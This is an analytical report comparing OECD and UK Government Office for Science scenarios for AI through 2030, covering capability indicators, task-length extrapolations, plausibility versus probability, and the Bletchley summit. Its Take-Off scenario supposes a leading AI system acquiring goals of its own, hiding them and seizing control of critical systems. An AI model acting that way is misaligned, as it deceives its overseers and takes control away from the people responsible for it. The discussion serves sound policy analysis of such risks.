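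OECD staff plotted the scores on a grid. They labelled important items "policy opportunities" if governments could influence them easily, and "heightened attention needed" if governments would find it hard to do so. They also calculated how much the experts disagreed about each item.

GO-Science's Futures Toolkit uses a similar grid, but its second axis is how certain a development is. Officials can therefore use the British grid to decide what their scenarios should vary, while the OECD's helps them identify where they might act. The OECD's importance score combines severity and probability, so a likely minor harm and an unlikely catastrophe could get the same score.

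Hamish Hobbs of the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit then took the most important fifth of the items, kept those in the upper half for actionability, and used them to draw up desirable and undesirable futures. In the desirable futures, governments control high-risk models, countries cooperate on safety and many people share the benefits. In the undesirable ones, criminals misuse AI, international competition undermines safety and a few people hold too much power. The plan was to build scenarios from these futures and look for policies that would lead towards the desirable ones, which is close to backcasting.

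Screening for actionability is a sensible way to find policies but a poor way to find out what could go wrong, because it would have excluded from the undesirable futures any risk that the experts considered very serious but almost impossible to reduce. At the same meeting, experts warned the OECD not to treat low actionability as low priority. Some also suspected that people had given high scores to whatever they already understood, such as AI safety, and that this might help explain why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits.

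### From a list to scenarios

The main result was the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), which appeared on 14 November 2024 and selects ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities. The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a summary of the report, gives the risks as:

- more sophisticated cyber-attacks
- manipulation and disinformation
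- races between companies or countries that put speed before safety
- AI systems whose objectives don't match human intentions
- excessive concentration of power
- accidents in critical systems
- invasive surveillance
- governments that cannot keep up with the technology
- systems too opaque for anyone to hold to account
- greater inequality

The OECD lists concentrated power as a separate risk, which GO-Science did not do in 2023. But the OECD's list of ten risks leaves out two of GO-Science's categories, irreversible dependence on AI and public concern that stops people from benefiting from AI. The OECD's policy priorities include clearer liability rules, bans on some harmful uses, compulsory disclosure and more money for safety research.

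A list like this gives a government an agenda, but it doesn't describe the world in which the policies would have to work. Lower inequality is among the ten benefits and higher inequality among the ten risks. Both are possible, but a scenario writer has to choose one and explain why it happened. The size of the benefits also depends heavily on what AI will be able to do. The OECD cites estimates of a 1 to 7 per cent rise in global GDP by 2033, and a speculative estimate of a tenfold increase over several decades if somebody builds AGI.

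The group met on the day the report came out. According to the OECD (2025), it discussed proposed projects on AI agents, "red lines" for high-risk industries and safety by design, but members mostly preferred scenarios, which they saw as the group's particular strength. One kind of scenario would explore how AI's capabilities might develop, and another would use those results to study effects on particular areas, such as healthcare, education or energy. One expert argued that the technology had to come first because nobody could predict its effects without understanding what it could do.

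In 2024 the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit worked with a forecasting company, Hypermind, on an exercise in which AI experts would estimate how likely various benefits and risks were. The OECD described the exercise as experimental and planned to compare the experts' answers with those of "superforecasters", people with good forecasting records who need not know much about AI. The scenarios that followed do not include probabilities.

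### Four speeds of progress

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, carried out the first part of this plan. Theirs is a working paper, so it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members, and it uses evidence up to October 2025. Each of the four scenarios has a historical analogy:

- **Progress Stalls:** The best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and still need detailed instructions and frequent checking. The speed of airliners similarly rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.
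- **Progress Slows:** AI is a useful assistant that can finish clearly defined tasks of hours or days. The model here is antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and more slowly afterwards.
- **Progress Continues:** AI completes many professional tasks that would take a person about a month, as long as the work is entirely digital. Computer chips improved at this kind of steady pace for five decades.
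- **Progress Accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks and can revise its own strategic goals. The cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate in a similar way.

The analogies show that technologies can follow any of these paths, but not which one AI will take.

To make the scenarios more precise, Hobbs and colleagues score each one on the OECD's nine AI capability indicators, which run from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The indicators include "metacognition", which covers whether a system can check its own reasoning and recognise what it doesn't know, and "robotic intelligence", which is the ability to act independently in the physical world.

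| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
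| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scale is too coarse to register some improvements. In Progress Slows, AI improves on all nine indicators, but on five of them by less than a full level, so the scores are the same as in Progress Stalls. Hobbs and colleagues describe the changes as "from 2025", but the OECD (2025) finalised the baseline ratings in November 2024. The ratings therefore miss almost a year of the progress that the paper discusses, including AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

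### Progress Continues, indicator by indicator

In this scenario, the largest gains are in problem solving and metacognition, which each rise two levels. AI outperforms professionals at many kinds of structured reasoning. It also detects and corrects its own mistakes, so it can work for long periods without losing track of a task. A person sets the overall direction and limits, and the AI carries out the rest of the work.

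Knowledge, learning and memory rises from 3 to 4. The system still can't learn continuously as people do, but it comes fairly close by combining a very large working memory, databases of key facts and regular retraining. Better memory also helps with social interaction, which reaches 3. The system remembers who people are and what they want, and can deal with several people at once, though it solves problems less well in complicated social situations than in purely digital ones. Language rises from 3 to 4, and the system can answer accurately on any expert topic.

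Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence reach only 3. Robots can do some complex jobs outside factories and warehouses, including some that involve working with people. Creativity and vision both rise to 4, but the narrative includes little detail about what this would look like in practice.

The main scenarios assume that AI abilities keep improving at roughly the same rates relative to each other as now. Each has two variants that drop this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of Progress Continues, memory stays at 3. This also lowers problem solving to 3 and social interaction to 2, because both depend on remembering context. In "Digital-Only AI", the two physical indicators stay at 2 and vision at 3. A ministry responsible for elderly care would need quite different plans for that variant than for the main scenario, but a tax authority's plans might barely change.

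The two variants of Progress Accelerates are AGI and superintelligence. For AGI, Hobbs and colleagues require a score of 5 on all nine indicators, including the physical ones. GO-Science's definition refers only to cognitive tasks, so the main version of Progress Accelerates would already count as AGI under it. GO-Science included superintelligence only as a wildcard in its first set of scenarios, while the OECD paper includes it among the plausible futures.

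### What the task lengths imply

The scenarios also have numbers attached, which come from METR's measure of task length. For software, the starting point is 137 minutes, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5, with a doubling time of seven months. (Another passage of the paper gives 217 minutes, probably because somebody misread 2 hours 17 minutes.) Hobbs and colleagues apply a different rule in each scenario:

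- In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing, at about 4 hours.
- In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, which gives 2 days by mid-2030.
- In Progress Continues, the length keeps doubling every seven months and reaches 24 days.
- In Progress Accelerates, each doubling comes 10 per cent faster than the last, and the result is more than a month.

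These "days" are 24 hours long, so they are easy to misread as working days. About eight doublings fit between late 2025 and mid-2030, and 137 minutes doubled eight times is about 585 hours. That is 24 days around the clock, or more than fourteen working weeks of 40 hours. The calculation for Progress Continues therefore implies projects of over three months, although the tasks in its narrative take roughly one month. Even the "2 days" in Progress Slows is 48 hours, which is more than a normal working week.

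Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent in the last rule "relatively arbitrary", and the timing depends heavily on it. The world described in Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30 per cent faster, and in 2034 if it came 3 per cent faster.

By February 2026, when the paper came out, METR's figure for software had reached 12 hours, three times the level at which it stops growing in Progress Stalls. Even the rule for Progress Accelerates gives less than five hours for that date if it starts from GPT-5's release in August 2025. METR's estimates are less certain for such long tasks, and the extrapolations were only one of several inputs to the scenarios. Still, Progress Stalls, in which AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025, was already hard to defend when the OECD published it.

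AI progress could still plateau, but at a higher level of capability than Progress Stalls describes. Hobbs and colleagues note that their trajectories could occur on other timescales, for example with fast progress until 2027 and none afterwards. Officials who want to use the scenario can therefore keep the plateau and replace the capabilities with those of current systems.

### Why the authors think all four are plausible

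For each scenario, Hobbs and colleagues set out the evidence on both sides. Most of it concerns four questions.

The computing power used to train leading AI models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Estimates suggest this growth could continue until 2030, when a training run might use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did. Such a run could need about 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with roughly 20 for all American data centres at the time of the estimate. Funding could also run out sooner if returns disappoint investors.

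**Will bigger training runs still produce much better models?** In rankings based on users' preferences, GPT-5 did not beat older OpenAI models, which some people took as a sign that progress was slowing. But GPT-5 scored 99.6 per cent on a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-4o. Some of the experts suggested that most users don't give chatbots hard enough problems to notice the difference.

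Hobbs and colleagues, like GO-Science, leave open whether the reasoning skills that models learn from training on easily checked problems help with open-ended ones.

**Can AI speed up AI research?** In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26 per cent faster. In another trial, experienced developers were about 20 per cent slower with AI tools, though they believed they were faster. That trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones.

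If the first three answers are discouraging, progress could slow or stall. The Progress Accelerates scenario becomes more likely if the fourth answer is yes. The paper treats all of these questions as open and concludes that there is not enough evidence to dismiss any of the scenarios.

They also interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 mostly matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. Some thought Progress Accelerates, or even superintelligence, was plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would match humans for decades. All nine accepted that a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

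Calling all four scenarios plausible hides the fact that the argument is stronger for some than for others. Hobbs and colleagues think it likely that researchers will find some useful new algorithms by 2030, and that even disappointing increases in scale will bring some improvement. On their own evidence, a complete stall was unlikely from the start. It would probably have required several things to go wrong at once, or one very large shock, such as a collapse in investment.

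### One variable or several?

The OECD scenarios differ in what AI can do. Hobbs and colleagues discuss regulation, investment, public opinion and geopolitics, but mainly as influences on how fast AI progresses. They don't describe who controls the systems in 2030, how many people use them or what happens to jobs. The Government Office for Science also sorts its 2026 scenarios by speed of progress, but lets other uncertainties vary within each trajectory.

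In the OECD's Progress Continues scenario, AI might do a month of professional work unaided, but the scenario doesn't indicate whether unemployment would rise. The British scenarios are more useful to an employment minister on that question. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI but very different labour markets, so the minister can compare them to look for policies that might lead to one outcome rather than the other.

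Whether AI could supervise a classroom depends on social interaction and perhaps on robotics. An education minister can't use GO-Science's work to assess these separately, because it reduces all of AI's abilities to a single capability score. The OECD's indicators at least distinguish a system that can solve any exam question from one that can manage thirty children.

The simpler design also makes test results easier to interpret. If a policy works in Progress Slows and fails in Progress Continues, the cause must be AI's capabilities, because little else has changed. A policy that fails in GO-Science's Take-Off might fail because the AI is so powerful, because the American government controls it or because nobody has noticed that it is pursuing its own goals. But a policy can fail for reasons unrelated to capability. For example, a licensing scheme for AI companies might work until people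 can download an equally good model for free, and testing it against the OECD scenarios would not expose this weakness.

Officials can combine the two sets by placing an OECD capability profile in a British scenario. For instance, the Digital-Only AI profile in the Transformation Economy scenario would threaten office jobs much more than manual ones. In 2024, the OECD's experts proposed a similar second stage, which would use capability scenarios to study particular sectors.

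### How independent are these exercises?

The OECD and GO-Science describe the middle of their ranges in very similar terms. In both, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take a person about a month, while humans provide high-level direction. The two teams were not separate, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they had reached this conclusion independently and from different evidence.

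The nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper included Jonas Sandbrink, who leads work on strategic awareness at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute then worked with GO-Science on the scenarios of June 2026. The British delegation also commented on the OECD paper, as did those of Brazil, Greece, India, Israel, Spain, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia and Türkiye. If one of these governments later endorses the OECD's range, its support will not be entirely independent.

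The links to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit, are even closer. Bengio, who leads that report, presented a draft to the OECD's expert group in November 2024 and was another of the nine interviewees. Hobbs and colleagues thank five members of his writing team. According to the OECD's web page on *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the paper contributed to the 2026 edition of the safety report. The OECD also has a seat on the safety report's advisory panel, along with the UN, the EU and 30 countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page.

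The exercises share data and methods as well as people. The OECD and GO-Science both rely on METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete, and both say this length doubles about every seven months. If software tasks are a poor guide to other kinds of work, both will be wrong in the same direction. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that wrote its own AI scenarios, took GO-Science's use of morphological analysis as support for choosing the same method, though two groups can use the same method without either having tested whether it works.

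Some overlap is unavoidable, because few people know the technology well and even fewer organisations measure it. Experts who talk to each other can correct each other's mistakes. The OECD deliberately invited people who disagreed, and its summaries record many of their disagreements. But when several official documents give the same range for 2030, a minister should treat them as closer to one well-informed opinion than to several.

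The two sets of scenarios differ most clearly in their slowest cases. The OECD includes a future in which AI stays at its 2025 level, whereas even GO-Science's most cautious scenarios of 2026 assume substantial further progress. Timing explains much of this difference, though some of it could reflect a real difference in judgement. The OECD used evidence up to October 2025, and GO-Science published eight months later, when AI had already passed the level assumed in the OECD's slowest scenario.

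## What does "plausible" mean here, and should scenarios carry probabilities?

The OECD and the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) call all their scenarios plausible but give none of them a probability. A minister deciding how much to spend on a safeguard therefore depends heavily on what "plausible" means.

In its full report on the 2023 scenarios, GO-Science said the experts it consulted "generally felt these scenarios could happen given the bounds of uncertainty". This defines plausibility by the judgment of one group of experts. GO-Science did not publish how many of them thought each scenario could happen, and a different group might have accepted different scenarios.

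The experts disagreed about Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, in which a company launches what may be an AGI. Some thought it implausible by 2030, while others found it "sufficiently plausible to be worth planning for". That phrase mixes likelihood with severity, because even an unlikely scenario can be worth planning for if it would be bad enough. An expert who gave the scenario a 2 per cent chance and another who gave it 40 per cent could both have described it that way.

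### Coherent, possible, plausible and probable

*Understanding "plausibility"* (Urueña, 2019) found that foresight researchers also have no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it, although scenario writers routinely treat plausibility as a requirement.

Plausibility is different from coherence, which only concerns whether the parts of a story fit together. GO-Science tested for coherence when it compared pairs of outcomes. The AI Disappoints scenario is still coherent, since weak models, impatient investors and low use fit together as well as they did in 2023. But it is no longer plausible, because AI passed the scenario's level of capability years before 2030.

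A plausible future has to be more than just possible. In 2023 GO-Science considered superintelligence by 2030 possible, but treated it as a wildcard and left it out of its scenarios. Probability is a matter of degree, and estimating it means comparing a future with everything else that might happen.

In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek and colleagues (2013) call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable", and they illustrate their criteria with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues at the OECD applied almost the reverse test, keeping all four of their scenarios because there was not enough evidence to dismiss any. GO-Science reasoned similarly about existential risk in 2023.

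The difference matters most where evidence is scarce. Nobody has seen an AI system automate AI research and rapidly improve itself, so that future would be unlikely to pass Wiek and colleagues' test but would easily pass the OECD's. Officials who use the stricter test may overlook anything new, while those who use the looser one may have to prepare for every disaster that nobody has disproved. GO-Science's experts could have used either test.

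Other British officials have put a number on plausibility. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published part of an edition of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's register of major threats. To include a risk, officials generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would occur in the next year, or other credible evidence. Over the seven years from 2023 to 2030, that annual chance adds up to about 1 in 14,000. A threshold this low makes sense for a list of risks to consider, but knowing that a scenario is "plausible" in this sense is little help in deciding how to divide a budget.

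### How people judge plausibility

Scenario planners often prefer "plausible" to "probable" because they hope it will make people think more widely. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. In a simulated scenario exercise, participants considered further waves of coronavirus in Britain or the future of the British housing market, and gave low and high values for outcomes such as the number of deaths. Depending on the condition, the researchers asked for extreme values that were still "probable", extreme values that were still "plausible", or "surprising" values.

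The "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly, and a follow-up analysis showed that participants understood the two words in much the same way. The "surprising" values were more extreme. Derbyshire and colleagues think this is because people judge plausibility by comparing a story with what they already know, as several earlier studies had found.

In 2023, GO-Science built its axes by describing two "plausible but extreme" outcomes for each uncertainty, nearly the same wording as in the experiment. If its experts reacted like the participants, the outcomes they described may have been too close to the AI they knew. The low end of the capability axis turned out to be too low. Asking the experts what would surprise them might have produced a wider range, though more extreme answers are not necessarily more accurate.

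Members of the public also judged plausibility, in workshops run by Thinks with support from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Thinks chose people in three locations, with varied backgrounds and opinions about AI.

In the first of the two workshops, held in person, participants discussed how they would rank safety, capability, use and constraints as priorities for AI in Britain. Facilitators then gave them summaries of the five scenarios and asked about the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each. In the second workshop, held online, participants reviewed the researchers' findings, chose the most important risks and opportunities, and discussed who should act on them. Thinks recorded the discussions and analysed the notes by theme.

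Their views on plausibility varied by scenario:

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** Participants found it largely plausible, and some thought it was "already starting to happen".
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** They considered both the scenario and its public backlash inevitable, though a few expected only "teething problems".
- **AI "Wild West":** They found it somewhat plausible if the government failed to regulate AI well.
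- **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge:** Opinions were mixed, but some found it quite plausible because AI was developing so fast.
- **AI Disappoints:** They were divided.

When Thinks asked whether job losses were plausible, participants said they were inevitable, which is a claim about probability. This fits the finding by Derbyshire and colleagues that people don't separate plausibility from probability. Participants also based their answers on current news and memories of earlier technological hype, as the research on plausibility would predict. They attached a reasonable condition about regulation to the "Wild West" scenario, but GO-Science had deliberately left new British policy out of the scenarios, so participants were partly judging the government.

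Workshop participants also noticed a possible problem with coherence. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, the economy benefits from automation, and they were confused about how it could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. GO-Science built this loss of spending into Transformation Economy in 2026, though there is no sign that the workshops led to the change.

The exercise can't show what the British public thinks. It involved 32 people, and GO-Science acknowledged that the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked. GO-Science described participants' views with words such as "some" and "largely" and gave no counts.

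### The case for leaving likelihoods out

In 2026 GO-Science wrote that estimating the likelihood of each scenario was outside the scope of its report. It uses scenarios mainly because of deep uncertainty, which means that people cannot agree on the probabilities or even the range of outcomes. Officials planning for AI, unlike a casino running a roulette table, don't have a full list of possible outcomes and the odds of each.

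GO-Science goes further, and too far, in claiming that this kind of uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". It rewrote its own scenarios in response to three years of new evidence. That evidence did not establish what AI will be like in 2030, but it narrowed the range by ruling out some of the slowest futures.

GO-Science had already listed weaknesses of numerical forecasting in the UK government's October 2023 paper. Forecasters have to make assumptions and may leave out important factors, such as what people could achieve by combining several AI systems, or how laws and public opinion will affect the use of AI. They may also draw on too narrow a group of experts. Surveys about when particular AI abilities will arrive go back to the early 1970s, but their questions and definitions differ, and some have small or unrepresentative samples.

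Most of these criticisms apply to scenarios too, because scenario writers also make assumptions, leave things out and rely on whichever experts are available. GO-Science added that forecasting works better when combined with qualitative insight, which is an argument for using both.

Scenario planners disagreed about whether to use probabilities long before frontier AI. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear war at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and saw no value in probabilities. Around 1970, Ian Wilson's team at General Electric assigned rough probabilities to its scenarios. Pierre Wack at Shell refused to, because he thought managers relied too much on financial forecasts and would treat any probability as another forecast. Wack's approach became far more popular, and Wilson later adopted it.

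Wack's successors argue against giving scenarios probabilities for several reasons. Managers who are given probabilities may plan for the most likely scenario and ignore the others, even though an unlikely one may be the most dangerous. Numbers also look more precise than the judgement behind them. And team members can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agree on how probable it is, so asking for probabilities may undermine the cooperation that makes the exercise useful.

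The argument about agreement is weaker than it looks. If one person means 2 per cent by "plausible" and another means 40, the team disagrees without knowing it, and the disagreement will surface when somebody has to pay for a policy.

The worry about ignoring unlikely dangers is more serious. Derbyshire and colleagues point out that a low probability may reflect weak knowledge rather than a safe world. British intelligence analysts deal with this by separately rating how likely a statement is to be true and how sound the basis for that judgement is, according to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*. GO-Science could do the same, for example by giving a future a 10 to 20 per cent chance with low confidence.

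There is also a technical obstacle to giving scenarios probabilities, which add up to 100 per cent only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. GO-Science's five scenarios meet neither condition, since it expects the real future to contain elements of each or to move from one to another. The three trajectories of the 2026 set, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, are much better suited to probabilities, because AI in 2030 could fit only one of them if the boundaries were clear.

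### Likelihoods in the reports themselves

GO-Science did not manage to avoid likelihoods. In October 2023 it called it "highly likely" that a few companies would continue to build the frontier models, without making clear whether it was using the intelligence analysts' scale. In full, that scale is:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
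| Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% or more |

Defence Intelligence developed the first version of the scale in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story. In published standards for analysts, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) expects them to use the scale and to explain any other wording for probability. GO-Science is not an intelligence agency and does not have to follow these standards, but its readers in government may well know the scale and assume that GO-Science uses it.

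In the 2026 report, GO-Science wrote that AI systems in 2030 "will likely" work more autonomously than today's, but the report's glossary doesn't define "likely". On the scale, the word would leave at least a one in four chance that they won't. GO-Science surely didn't intend that, since AI becomes more capable in all five of its scenarios.

Some of the key findings imply a likelihood for particular scenarios. GO-Science expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, but in the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. If concentration is the expected outcome, Open Frontier must be less likely than not, although GO-Science never stated this.

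GO-Science also relies on likelihoods when it tells officials to ask whether their proposal, or a sudden shock, would make certain scenarios more likely. Officials can answer in general terms, but they cannot tell whether a change in likelihood matters without some idea of how likely the scenario was to begin with.

Another part of the government has published likelihoods about AI without apparent difficulty. In January 2024, the date on GO-Science's first full report, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber-attacks over the next two years. It linked its terms to the intelligence scale, and did so again in its May 2025 assessment of the threat up to 2027. The NCSC's task was easier because it covered one kind of harm over a short period, but GO-Science's 2026 scenarios extend only four years ahead, so the two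 tasks are now more alike.

### Why detail misleads

Readers who receive no probabilities will probably supply their own, and a well-written scenario encourages them to guess too high. Take-Off, the most extreme scenario of 2026, includes these six features:

1. AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029.
2. The American government and the leading companies form a partnership that controls the best systems.
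3. China nationalises its AI sector.
4. The leading system acquires goals of its own during training.
5. It hides them well enough to gain control of critical systems.
6. Unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy grows rapidly.

Suppose each of the six features has a 70 per cent chance of occurring, given that all the earlier ones have occurred. The chance that all six occur is then about 12 per cent (0.7⁶), even though each step looks fairly likely. If the chance at each step is 50 per cent, the chance of all six is below 2 per cent.

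Every detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, but often makes it more convincing, because readers can see how one event leads to another. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, even though its version required an extra event.

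The same calculation can mislead in the other direction if officials conclude that Take-Off is too unlikely to worry about. Most policies depend on only some of the scenario's features. A test for hidden goals would be useful whether or not China nationalised its AI companies, and a system could hide its goals in a world that otherwise looked nothing like Take-Off. Officials should therefore estimate the probability of the events that would make their policy succeed or fail. That probability will usually be higher than the probability of the full scenario.

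### When is a safeguard worth its cost?

An invented example shows how much a decision can depend on probability. Suppose a safeguard costs £2 billion in every scenario. It prevents losses of £30 billion in Take-Off, £5 billion in Open Frontier and nothing in the other three. For simplicity, the scenarios here are separate outcomes, and "Take-Off" covers any future in which the £30 billion loss would occur.

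If Open Frontier has a probability of 20 per cent, it contributes £1 billion to the average loss that the safeguard prevents. The safeguard costs £2 billion, so it pays for itself on average only if Take-Off contributes more than another £1 billion. If *p* is the probability of Take-Off, that contribution is £30*p* billion, so *p* must be above about 3 per cent.

Officials therefore don't need to agree on a precise figure. Someone who gives Take-Off a 5 per cent chance and someone who gives it 40 per cent should both buy the safeguard. Only someone whose estimate is below about 3 per cent should object, so officials need only debate whether the probability is that low. This weakens the objection that experts could never agree on probabilities, because they often need to agree only on whether the probability is above a threshold.

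The threshold depends on the other estimates. If Open Frontier has zero probability, Take-Off needs a probability of almost 7 per cent for the safeguard to be worthwhile. If Open Frontier has a probability above 40 per cent, the safeguard is worthwhile even if Take-Off is impossible.

Knowing that both scenarios are plausible would not settle any of this. A future with a 1 in 14,000 chance could qualify for the national risk register but would be far too unlikely to justify this safeguard on its own.

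### Can officials decide without probabilities?

One method that needs no probabilities is minimax regret. Regret here means the difference between what officials get in a scenario and the best they could have got if they had known that it was coming. For each option, they find the scenario with the greatest regret, and then choose the option for which this worst case is smallest. In billions of pounds, the example looks like this:

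| Scenario | Losses prevented, minus the cost | Regret if officials buy the safeguard | Regret if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-Off | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Open Frontier | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Each of the other three | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The maximum regret is £2 billion with the safeguard and £28 billion without it, so officials should buy it. Choosing the option with the lowest maximum regret suits deep uncertainty and reflects a sensible attitude to irreversible disasters.

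But the result depends on which scenarios are in the table. Without Take-Off, the safeguard still wins narrowly, by 2 to 3, because of Open Frontier. If officials remove Open Frontier as well, the safeguard loses. If the safeguard cost £4 billion, officials should still buy it, but only if Take-Off is in the set. This holds even if everyone thinks Take-Off has a one in a million chance.

With Take-Off included, minimax regret would recommend the safeguard at any price below £15 billion. An official who weighed average costs and benefits would pay that much only if Take-Off had a probability of about 47 per cent. Minimax regret therefore still depends on a judgement of probability, which whoever chose the scenarios has in effect already made. In GO-Science's case, experts voted on a shortlist in which likelihood was not a criterion.

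People who use the scenarios also make judgements about likelihood. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set, it kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and treated high capability as a starting assumption. This gave the two slow-progress scenarios a weight of zero. Progress in late 2026 supports the department's choice, but it is still a judgement about likelihood, and it is easier to challenge if officials state it as one.

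Some scenario planners try to avoid the problem by telling managers to consider every scenario equally likely. With five scenarios, that means 20 per cent each. This is a strong claim about Take-Off, and the figure would change if GO-Science added a sixth scenario.

### Joining scenarios to forecasts

In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) argue that planners should explore combinations of plausibility and probability and don't have to choose between them. They say that treating the two as a choice has divided the field into rival schools, but they call their proposals tentative.

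Millett describes a method for combining scenarios with probabilities that has existed since the 1970s. It comes from the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation, and uses up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes. Experts give every outcome a starting probability and estimate how much each would raise or lower the chances of the others. A computer program then works out which combinations of outcomes occur most often. GO-Science's experts also compared pairs of outcomes, but they only decided whether a pair could occur together. With Battelle's method, they could have recorded that high capability made open access less likely, instead of having to either keep or discard the pair.

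Millett worked on more than a hundred projects, mostly with this kind of method, so he has an interest in defending it. His best argument is that without probabilities, in his experience, teams favour the scenarios they find most interesting, which often reflect wishful thinking or the culture of the organisation. Having to give a probability makes people explain their reasons, and they can revise it when something changes. If officials had given AI Disappoints a probability in January 2024, they would have had an obvious reason to lower it during 2025, well before GO-Science replaced the scenario. Millett admits that the method takes more time than most workshops allow and doesn't suit every organisation.

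Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a lighter version in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Tetlock is a psychologist known for studying people who forecast unusually well. Planners first write scenarios, then draw up groups of short-term questions whose answers would show which future is getting closer. Forecasters give each possible answer a probability, and the forecasts are later checked against what happened. The scenarios help planners ask about things that forecasters might not have considered, and planners can use the forecasts to decide which scenarios deserve more attention.

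The safeguard example shows how this could work for AI. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The large losses in Take-Off also require such an AI to hide its goals and gain control of critical systems. If the chance of reaching that capability is 35 per cent, the £2 billion safeguard is worth buying as long as the losses would follow in about one in ten of the cases where AI reaches it. At 65 per cent, one in twenty is enough. Someone who gives the capability only a 2 per cent chance should reject the safeguard even if the losses were certain to follow.

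Officials who disagree about the safeguard can then tell whether they disagree about how fast AI will improve or how dangerous it would be. For the first, they could ask whether an AI system will complete a month-long research project without human help by the end of 2027. For the second, they could ask whether testers will catch a leading model hiding its goals outside a test designed to provoke it. GO-Science already tells officials to identify what to monitor to know which future is approaching. They would only have to add a probability and a date to each item and check later whether they were right.

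## Did the scenario work shape the AI summits?

GO-Science wrote its first scenarios with a particular meeting in mind. In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), officials explain that they developed the scenarios quickly "to feed into" the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Whether the scenarios actually influenced the summit is a separate matter, and there are three ways to test it:

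- **Timing:** Did the work exist before the decision, so that the people deciding could have used it?
- **Traces:** Did participants cite the work, or repeat its wording or arguments?
- **Difference:** Would the decision have been different without it?

Scenario work that came after a summit's decisions cannot have influenced them. Similar wording and citations are easy to misread as signs of influence, because two documents can resemble each other if their writers spoke to the same experts, and politicians often cite research to support something they have already decided. The test closest to what people mean by influence is whether the summit would have turned out differently without the scenarios. Nobody can rerun the summit to find out, so the answer depends on how well other causes explain what happened.

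### What the government settled before the paper came out

- **April 2023:** GO-Science begins its research and its talks with experts, which continue until September.
- **24 May:** Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, which The National (2023) quotes, mentions risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".
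- **7 June:** Sunak announces the summit.
- **24 August:** The government names the venue and the dates, according to Wingate (2023), in *Rishi Sunak announces Bletchley Park as site of autumn AI summit*.
- **4 September:** The government publishes five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international cooperation, safety measures for companies, joint research, and a demonstration of the good that safe AI can do.
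- **25 September:** DSIT publishes the summit's scope, which concentrates on misuse and loss of control.
- **16 October:** DSIT publishes the programme, including the topics of all eight round tables.
- **25 October:** GO-Science's paper comes out.
- **1–2 November:** The summit takes place.

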